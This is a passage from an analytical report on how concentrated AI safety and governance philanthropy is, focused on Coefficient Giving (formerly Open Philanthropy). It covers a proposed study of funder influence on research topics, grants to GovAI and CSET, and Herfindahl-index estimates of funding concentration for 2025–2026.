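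The study has no information on funders, so it can't show whether donors caused the gap. Its categories would also make funding data hard to add. Roytburg and Miller put "AI governance" and "AI regulation" on the ethics list, so a paper about licensing dangerous AI systems could count as ethics, although critics who say donors steered the field would see it as the kind of work Open Philanthropy favoured.

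*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compares what companies and universities study. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. The authors used language models to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They credited each institution by its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

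The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. According to the authors, only academics still pay attention to ethics and bias. The authors searched titles and abstracts for high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These appeared in about 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities'. They put hiring and recruiting under a "commercial" heading, which matched the equivalent of 16 university papers and five company papers in more than five years.

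The sample includes only papers that mention language models and related terms, and much hiring software uses older methods, so the sample doesn't show that hardly anyone was studying hiring software. Its citation counts are also sensitive to omissions. The paper acknowledges that the data omit the final version of an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised the company's total from 17,709 to more than 30,000.

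The paper attributes the neglect of some topics to commercial incentives and the philosophy of existential risk, and names FHI among the institutions that spread that philosophy. FHI had large grants from Open Philanthropy, but the paper's dataset doesn't include funding, so it can't show whether those grants affected research. The dataset also leaves out Oxford, Georgetown, RAND and every think tank, which together received most of Open Philanthropy's governance money. The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation supported the paper, and a fair study of how donors shape research would have to examine them too.

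### A study that could answer the question

A study of Open Philanthropy's influence would have to include think tanks and follow people over time. It could work like this:

1. Collect AI governance publications from about 2015 onward, including think-tank reports and forum posts as well as journal articles. Have readers sort them by topic without knowing who paid.
2. Link each author to grants by date, including grants that reached the author through an employer.
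3. Compare authors before and after their first grant with unfunded authors who had been writing on similar subjects.
4. Count papers on every topic across the whole field each year, including those by newcomers and by people who later left.

The list of topics would include the six subjects in Coefficient's 2026 call for proposals, to cover what the funder wanted, and the near-term harms that its critics name, such as bias and loss of privacy, to cover much of the rest. A paper could have more than one topic, since an audit method might serve both hiring software and far more capable systems. *Whose Safety?* found that peer-reviewed safety papers rarely cover catastrophic risks, so forum posts matter too.

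The third step is the hardest to do well, and an invented example shows why it matters. Suppose 40 funded authors and 40 similar unfunded ones publish the following numbers of papers a year:

| Group and topic | Before the grants | After the grants |
|---|---|---|
| Funded, catastrophic risk | 10 | 40 |
| Funded, near-term harms | 30 | 30 |
| Unfunded, catastrophic risk | 10 | 20 |
| Unfunded, near-term harms | 30 | 45 |

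Funded authors wrote 30 more papers on catastrophic risk than before and the same number on near-term harms. Unfunded authors wrote 10 more on catastrophic risk and 15 more on near-term harms. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the grants added 20 papers on catastrophic risk and displaced 15 on near-term harms. The funded authors' output alone does not show this displacement.

Researchers have made similar comparisons in other fields. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who won US government energy grants with similar scientists who didn't. After the award, the winners' papers moved closer to the grant's topic than the others' did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an agency that tries to attract newcomers to clean energy, and smaller for general calls for proposals.

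Shifts in research topics caused by funding may not last. *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new direction* compared 10,475 British scientists, matching those with grants on subjects the funder chose to those with grants for their own ideas. According to a summary on Knowledge Pixels, the first group shifted their interests slightly more, but both groups tended to return to their earlier interests after the grants ended. A study of Swiss and Norwegian grants, described in Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape*, also found no change in the longer term.

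If AI governance is similar, Open Philanthropy probably changed established researchers' subjects only a little. Their return to earlier subjects after a grant ended would be hard to observe, though, because funders often renew their grants. A researcher whose institute has had the same donor for eight years has no period after the grant to examine.

### Trying it on GovAI and CSET

GovAI would be a natural test case, since it publishes a lot and Open Philanthropy has funded it for years. But four of its grants show how little the funder's records reveal about topics:

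| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $450,000 | General support |
| 2021 | $2,537,600 | Research and training |
| September 2022 | $50,532 | Workshop on compute strategy |
| February 2025 | $2,995,207 | General support |

The last entry, from Longterm Wiki's *GovAI*, combines two grants. Only the workshop grant has a specific topic, the computing power needed for AI, and it makes up less than 1 percent of the money. A researcher would have to link the rest to everything GovAI published.

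Muehlhauser said, in rough terms, that the funder hoped GovAI would help show how AI might develop and which policy goals would improve the outcome. Almost any paper on advanced AI would fit that description, so finding that GovAI's output fits it would prove little.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also makes the dates misleading. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper whose lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at GovAI, proposes rules for the most capable AI models. It fits the interests of Open Philanthropy, which had been funding GovAI for three years. But by then OpenAI's chief executive had asked Congress for a licensing system, and anyone who studied AI policy had reason to write about one. Several of the paper's co-authors worked at OpenAI, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* cites the paper as an example of company research. The paper could therefore be evidence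 of a funder's influence, a company's influence or a response to the news.

The best way around this is to limit the main comparison to work finished before ChatGPT came out, which would cover about two and a half years of GovAI's output after its May 2020 grant and nearly four years of CSET's after its launch grant. For later years, comparing funded with unfunded authors would remove the influence of events that affected both groups equally.

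CSET poses a different problem because it didn't exist before its first grant. Researchers could look at what its staff published in their previous jobs, but some came from government and may have published little. They could instead compare CSET's reports with those of similar centres that had other donors. The Russell Sage Foundation's *How Funding Sources Impact University Energy Center Attitudes Towards Natural Gas* describes a model for this, in which Douglas Almond and two colleagues at Columbia analysed more than a million sentences from 26 university energy centres with different funders. For CSET, the comparison would cover the choice of topics and the attitude to regulation, which Open Philanthropy had considered before making the grant.

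### Funders pick people who already agree

Open Philanthropy looked for people whose work it already found useful. Someone who was turning toward catastrophic risk in 2019 might have applied for a grant in 2020 and written about little else by 2021, even without the money. A matched author with the same publications in 2018 might never have had that interest, so comparing the two would make a change already under way look like an effect of the grant.

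Comparing grant winners with rejected applicants would reduce this problem, as it would for fellowships and student groups. In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) compared winners with both rejected applicants and similar people who hadn't applied. If Coefficient shared its rejected proposals, they would also show what the applicants had planned to study.

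Funders can also change a field through selection, so the study shouldn't simply remove it. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) used thought experiments to examine how researchers respond to grants of different sizes and lengths. It concludes that grants probably matter more for who works in an area than for how they work. A field can narrow through who stays and who leaves, even if no author changes topic. Only the yearly count of all topics, including work by people who left, would show this.

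A study that compares funded authors with unfunded ones could also understate the funder's influence. Many of the unfunded authors probably hoped for a grant from the same funder, read its calls and went to the same conferences. If they moved toward its topics too, the two groups would differ less. A comparison group from another field would avoid this, but it would be less similar to the funded authors in other ways.

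The field may also be too small for a precise answer. Suppose the share of an author's papers on catastrophic risk changes over a few years for many reasons, and these changes have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 40 funded and 40 unfunded authors, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 13 points, so the study could easily miss a real effect of 10 points. With 400 authors in each group, the margin would fall to about 4 points, but there were probably too few funded authors before ChatGPT for that.

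## Whether funding became less concentrated after 2023

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the money for AI safety in 2025. Its share will probably fall to between 50 and 62 percent in 2026, even though it expects to more than double its spending. Most of these figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists 13 funders, including Manifund itself, a website where donors support projects in public. Manifund last updated the list on 1 November 2026, so the 2026 figures are still forecasts.

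| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
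| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total. A single funder gives an index of 1, two equal funders give 0.5, and ten equal funders give 0.1.

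In 2025 Coefficient's share was 409 ÷ 566, or 0.72, which squares to 0.52. The other funders' squared shares add 0.02, for an index of 0.54. In 2026 Coefficient's expected share is 0.54, which squares to 0.29. The others add 0.04, so the index would fall to 0.33, the same as with three equal funders.

The other funders together expect to increase their funding from $157 million to $852 million, and the OpenAI Foundation accounts for over a third of the increase. The table slightly overstates the fall in concentration because it has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which had already begun making grants. If Astralis gave $20 million that year, the 2025 index would be 0.51.

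### How reliable the forecast is

Several of the 2026 entries are guesses. Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI risks, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but it had not published a list of them by November. Manifund also cites a report that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes by late September, so $250 million for AI safety alone looks high.

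The actual figure for Longview, which advises rich donors and runs its own funds, could be well above or below the $200 million in its entry. That number was a target in hiring material that Longview has since removed. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated about $350 million for 2026 by doubling the first-half rise in the total on Longview's website, from $89 million to $266 million. But Longview has most recently said only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025, when it directed $75 million across all its causes.

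Even Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is uncertain, because one of its job advertisements described about $1 billion as covering both AI and biosecurity. In September 2026, however, it wrote that it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and training, and counted over $150 million for biosecurity separately. It had committed $352 million to the AI work in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The September statement is more detailed and probably the better guide.

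Some of Moskovitz's money also appears under other names. He is paying for $29 million of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. The next table shows how much each of these uncertainties could matter.

| Assumption about 2026 | Coefficient's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's figures | 54% | 0.33 |
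| $150 million of Coefficient's total is for biosecurity | 50% | 0.29 |
| Longview moves $350 million | 50% | 0.30 |
| Moskovitz's gifts through the other two funds count as Coefficient's | 56% | 0.35 |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives only $130 million and Longview $75 million | 62% | 0.41 |

The index falls in every case, so concentration probably did fall from 2025 to 2026. Whether it had changed before then is much less clear. Coefficient's AI spending, on its own narrower count, rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving fell from $41 million to $35 million. Together with Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund, they gave about $245 million in 2024, of which Coefficient's share was 69 percent. Its share in 2025, on the same narrower count, was also 69 percent. The 2024 total leaves out several smaller funders, so Coefficient's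 true share that year was probably lower, and concentration may have risen in 2025.

### Climate philanthropy as a comparison

In its October 2025 appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, far more than the $245 million above. If the smaller funders gave another $50 million, the total would be about $295 million, and climate philanthropy would be 30 to 50 times as large.

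Coefficient may have counted donors that Manifund doesn't list, or included policy grants that its $168 million figure leaves out. But if its estimate is right and $168 million is all it gave, its share in 2024 was 22 to 37 percent, which doesn't fit well with its description of the funding as concentrated. The 2026 forecast of $1.85 billion would cut the gap with climate funding to between five and eight times. Climate has a much larger pool of donors, but comparing totals doesn't show how concentrated that pool is.

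### Governance without the technical work

None of these totals separates governance research from technical safety, and no one seems to have published a reliable breakdown. Manifund's database, Trace, tracks $3.5 billion in grants, but Manifund warns that AI did most of the sorting by topic and that some totals are guesses. Trace itemises only 9 percent of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated giving, so nobody can sort the rest by topic.

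Coefficient Giving's public list shows $324 million in 2025 from the fund that covers technical safety, governance and training. It says $157 million went to technical safety, which leaves about $167 million for everything else, a rough upper limit on governance funding. If a third of that went to governance, the total would be about $56 million in one year, half of what Open Philanthropy gave mainly for governance in all the years before 2023. The public list omits some grants, so the true figure could be higher.

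GovAI is an example of this growth. Open Philanthropy's grant list shows four grants to it between November 2024 and February 2025, totaling $4.4 million, compared with $3.0 million in all the years before 2023.

The Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister organisation, is the best evidence that governance funding has become less concentrated. It funds work on AI safety and governance in Europe and Asia, including China, and its grantees include the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. In 2026 it had raised more than $60 million by August. Its money comes from well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and it accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

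Coefficient's share of long-term AI governance funding has probably fallen a good deal since 2023, unless Astralis spends most of its money on training and technical work. Before 2023, Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, supplied about 95 percent of the grants traceable to long-term governance, mostly through CSET. If Astralis spends its expected $100 million entirely on governance in 2026, Coefficient would have to spend $400 million on governance, or 40 percent of its whole AI budget, to supply 80 percent of the two funders' combined total. Astralis's funding will help an institute in Brussels or Singapore more than one in Washington, where Astralis doesn't focus.

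### Old donors and new ones

According to the earlier edition of the bulletin, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in AI safety for a long time. Longview dates from 2018, and Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund from 2019. Most of the growth in 2026 therefore comes from people who were already worried about advanced AI and now have more to spend. The attention ChatGPT brought to AI did not attract many rich donors who had never worried about the subject.

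Even so, these donors do not all have the same priorities. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on AI misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and digital minds. Longview has run a private fund for digital minds, so a researcher in that area has other places to apply if Good Ventures loses interest again. Jaan Tallinn, who started the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants limits on how fast companies can develop AI, certification of data centres, and off-switches.

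The donors' interests may also be converging. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that about 86 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant money went to AI. Its author thought the fund had once supported a wider range of work, including on nuclear war and general disaster preparation, but had not analysed earlier years in the same depth.

Some newer donors are more independent of this circle. The German technology investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund, which supports people rather than predefined projects and accepts applications at any time. Its topics include international agreements and AI's gradual effects on how people develop and behave, which might interest psychologists who have never thought about extinction risk. Beckers is not entirely outside the circle, because Astralis quotes him on its homepage.

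The OpenAI Foundation's four priorities are engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effect on young people. Only the last is missing from Coefficient's main AI programme, and Berger told Smith that the two organisations' subjects "overlap a bunch". A scholar whom Coefficient rejects can't simply turn to the foundation, because it has no application route for AI safety work and owns a large stake in OpenAI, one of the companies that governance researchers study.

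### Who chooses the grants

The index counts organisations, but an applicant cares about how many people might independently approve a grant. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has 75 of the funders' 140 full-time AI safety staff, or 54 percent, the same as its expected share of the money.

The field is a little less concentrated than the staff numbers suggest, because part-time judges also help choose grants. Twelve recommenders chose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants in 2026, and Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka set up that July, had confirmed 15 evaluators by November. Habryka had accused Good Ventures in 2024 of blacklisting people and groups. An applicant whom Coefficient has rejected can now get some of Moskovitz's money through Habryka's evaluators. Counting donors would not show this change, because the money still comes from Moskovitz.

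The judges do seem to choose differently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $2–4 million through the Freedom Track of its 2026 round, but its recommenders awarded $31 million. In a discussion of his post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser wrote that he did not know many of the groups in the fund's latest batch. Many of the others had received Coefficient grants before.

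Several funders rely on the same people, however. JueYan Zhang, who founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the board that advises Schmidt Sciences on AI safety. So does Ajeya Cotra, who left Coefficient in 2025. The head of Schmidt's AI safety programme moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. These are normal career moves in a small field, but they make it more likely that different funders will find the same proposals odd.

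Their grantees also overlap. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the safety group's main supporters. It also names CSET, which Open Philanthropy launched and funded. Having several supporters makes FAR.AI less dependent on any one donor than it would be with Coefficient alone, but it does little to help someone whose questions none of those supporters likes.

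More funders don't guarantee more tolerance, either. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because of the researcher's public statements, which it called contrary to its values. Manifund does not report what the statements were, so the case can't be counted as punishment for criticising a funder. But it does show that a funder other than Coefficient has openly withdrawn support over what someone said in public.

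The number of donors could become an even worse guide to concentration if new donors follow Coefficient's advice. In October 2025, Coefficient was advising more than 20 donors on AI safety. By May 2026, Muehlhauser put the number at dozens, some with billions of dollars to give, and expected Good Ventures alone to give about $1 billion for AI. If ten new donors each added $100 million to the 2026 total, the index calculated by donor would fall from 0.33 to 0.15. But if Coefficient chose the grants for all ten, the index calculated by decision-maker would rise to 0.51, nearly back to its 2025 level.

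Muehlhauser also said that grantees find it hard to become independent because money from outside Coefficient is scarcer, and that some good organisations are short of money because they are trying to find other funders.

### Small grants for individuals

One source of money for people starting out in the field has shrunk. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, but its public database shows 20 in 2025 and 13 in 2026. In August 2026 the organisation that ran it replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with one full-time employee and about $1 million. By November the new fund had not reported any grants.

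BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, has taken over much of this work. It had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all of them that year, and awards the smaller ones in about five days on average. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, more than a third of the $71 million BlueDot has raised, and in September handed over its own programme for people changing careers. Individuals can get money much faster than before, but much of it still depends on Coefficient. Many funders other than BlueDot want larger projects. In its last governance call, Coefficient wrote that projects needing less than $200,000 a year should ideally go to other funders, although it would consider them if others had turned them down.

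### Foundations outside AI safety

Manifund's table leaves out most foundations that fund work on near-term harms. In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a coalition of ten foundations, including Ford, Mellon, Omidyar and Mozilla, that would spend $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, about as much as Astralis or Macroscopic expects to give in 2026.

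The coalition's first grants funded work on different questions. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 each for recipients including the AI Now Institute, to study AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. Another $3 million will help libraries involve local communities in decisions about AI. The remaining $10 million was for an open call, announced in September, for projects on education, work and the arts led by the communities concerned (Humanity AI, 2026). Humanity AI particularly wants applicants who had not thought they had a role in shaping AI.

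The $18 million is less than a fifth of one year's average, so the coalition will have to speed up or count its members' separate grants to reach $500 million. The coalition now gives scholars of AI and wages a large alternative to Coefficient, but it doesn't do much for those who study how to verify a treaty on advanced AI. One member does support some work on severe risks. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from different countries to work on reducing AI's risks.

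The McGovern Foundation is another large donor missing from the table. Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) reports more than $75 million in AI grants that year. Much of this pays for uses of AI, such as farming advice, but the foundation also gave the ACLU Foundation $500,000 for work on AI policy and tests for online discrimination. Adding $75 million for McGovern and $100 million for Humanity AI to the 2026 table would lower Coefficient's share to 49 percent and the index to 0.28.

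Funding for research on near-term harms is also concentrated. The European AI & Society Fund's *Funding landscape review* (2023) found that its grantees relied heavily on three foundations, the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate, especially for running costs. Several grantees were worried because some of these foundations were reconsidering their strategies. Researchers in both camps have had reason to fear losing their jobs if one foundation changed its mind. The fund itself now pools money from 18 donors, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

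Governments still offer little funding for AI governance research, and the field has no equivalent of the National Institutes of Health. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for technical alignment research, with contributions from Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. In the United States, two federal research agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per project for work on understanding and controlling AI systems. A treaty specialist would struggle to qualify for either program.

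### How far Coefficient widened its own subjects

Coefficient could also reduce the harm from concentration by funding a wider range of questions. Its clearest step towards this was a 2026 call for work on global health in an era of transformative AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* says Coefficient expected to spend $10–30 million on the call and would accept applications until 21 August. The suggested topics included how poorer countries could adapt when AI disrupts their labour markets, and what laws and clinical trial systems they would need to benefit from new medicines.

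This funding was a real change, because in 2016 Karnofsky had expected to leave job losses from automation mostly to others. But it equals only 1 to 3 percent of what Coefficient plans to spend on AI in 2026, and applicants still had to assume that AI had transformed the world. An economist could have applied to study what happens to Manila's call centres if AI does most office work, but a study of workers already replaced by existing software would have been a poor fit.

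Coefficient Giving's policy work has also changed. In July 2026, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would gradually take over its American AI policy work from Muehlhauser. Watney had worked at the free-market R Street Institute and the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute before co-founding the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy supported early on. In *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, the new team says it wants to support "durable cross-partisan coalitions". That would be a marked change from the years when Good Ventures declined to fund some conservative work.

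The new team gives Coefficient a second person leading its work on American policy, and Watney's priorities may differ from Muehlhauser's. Each of the team's grantmakers will direct tens of millions of dollars a year. Four of them directing $30 million each would give more in a year than Open Philanthropy gave mainly for governance in all the years before 2023. A handful of people would still choose the topics, and Coefficient had not yet hired most of them when it advertised the jobs.

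Coefficient's largest new funding calls are still tied to catastrophic risk. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million to start AI safety organisations and automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient also publishes a list of initiatives it wants people to start, and its staff now seek out founders. Muehlhauser's examples of missing projects include a credible scorecard of AI companies, better technology for verifying agreements, and more specialised outside auditors. A scorecard could embarrass OpenAI and Anthropic, and auditors could examine bias as well as sabotage, but the ideas for these projects would still have come from Coefficient rather than from researchers.
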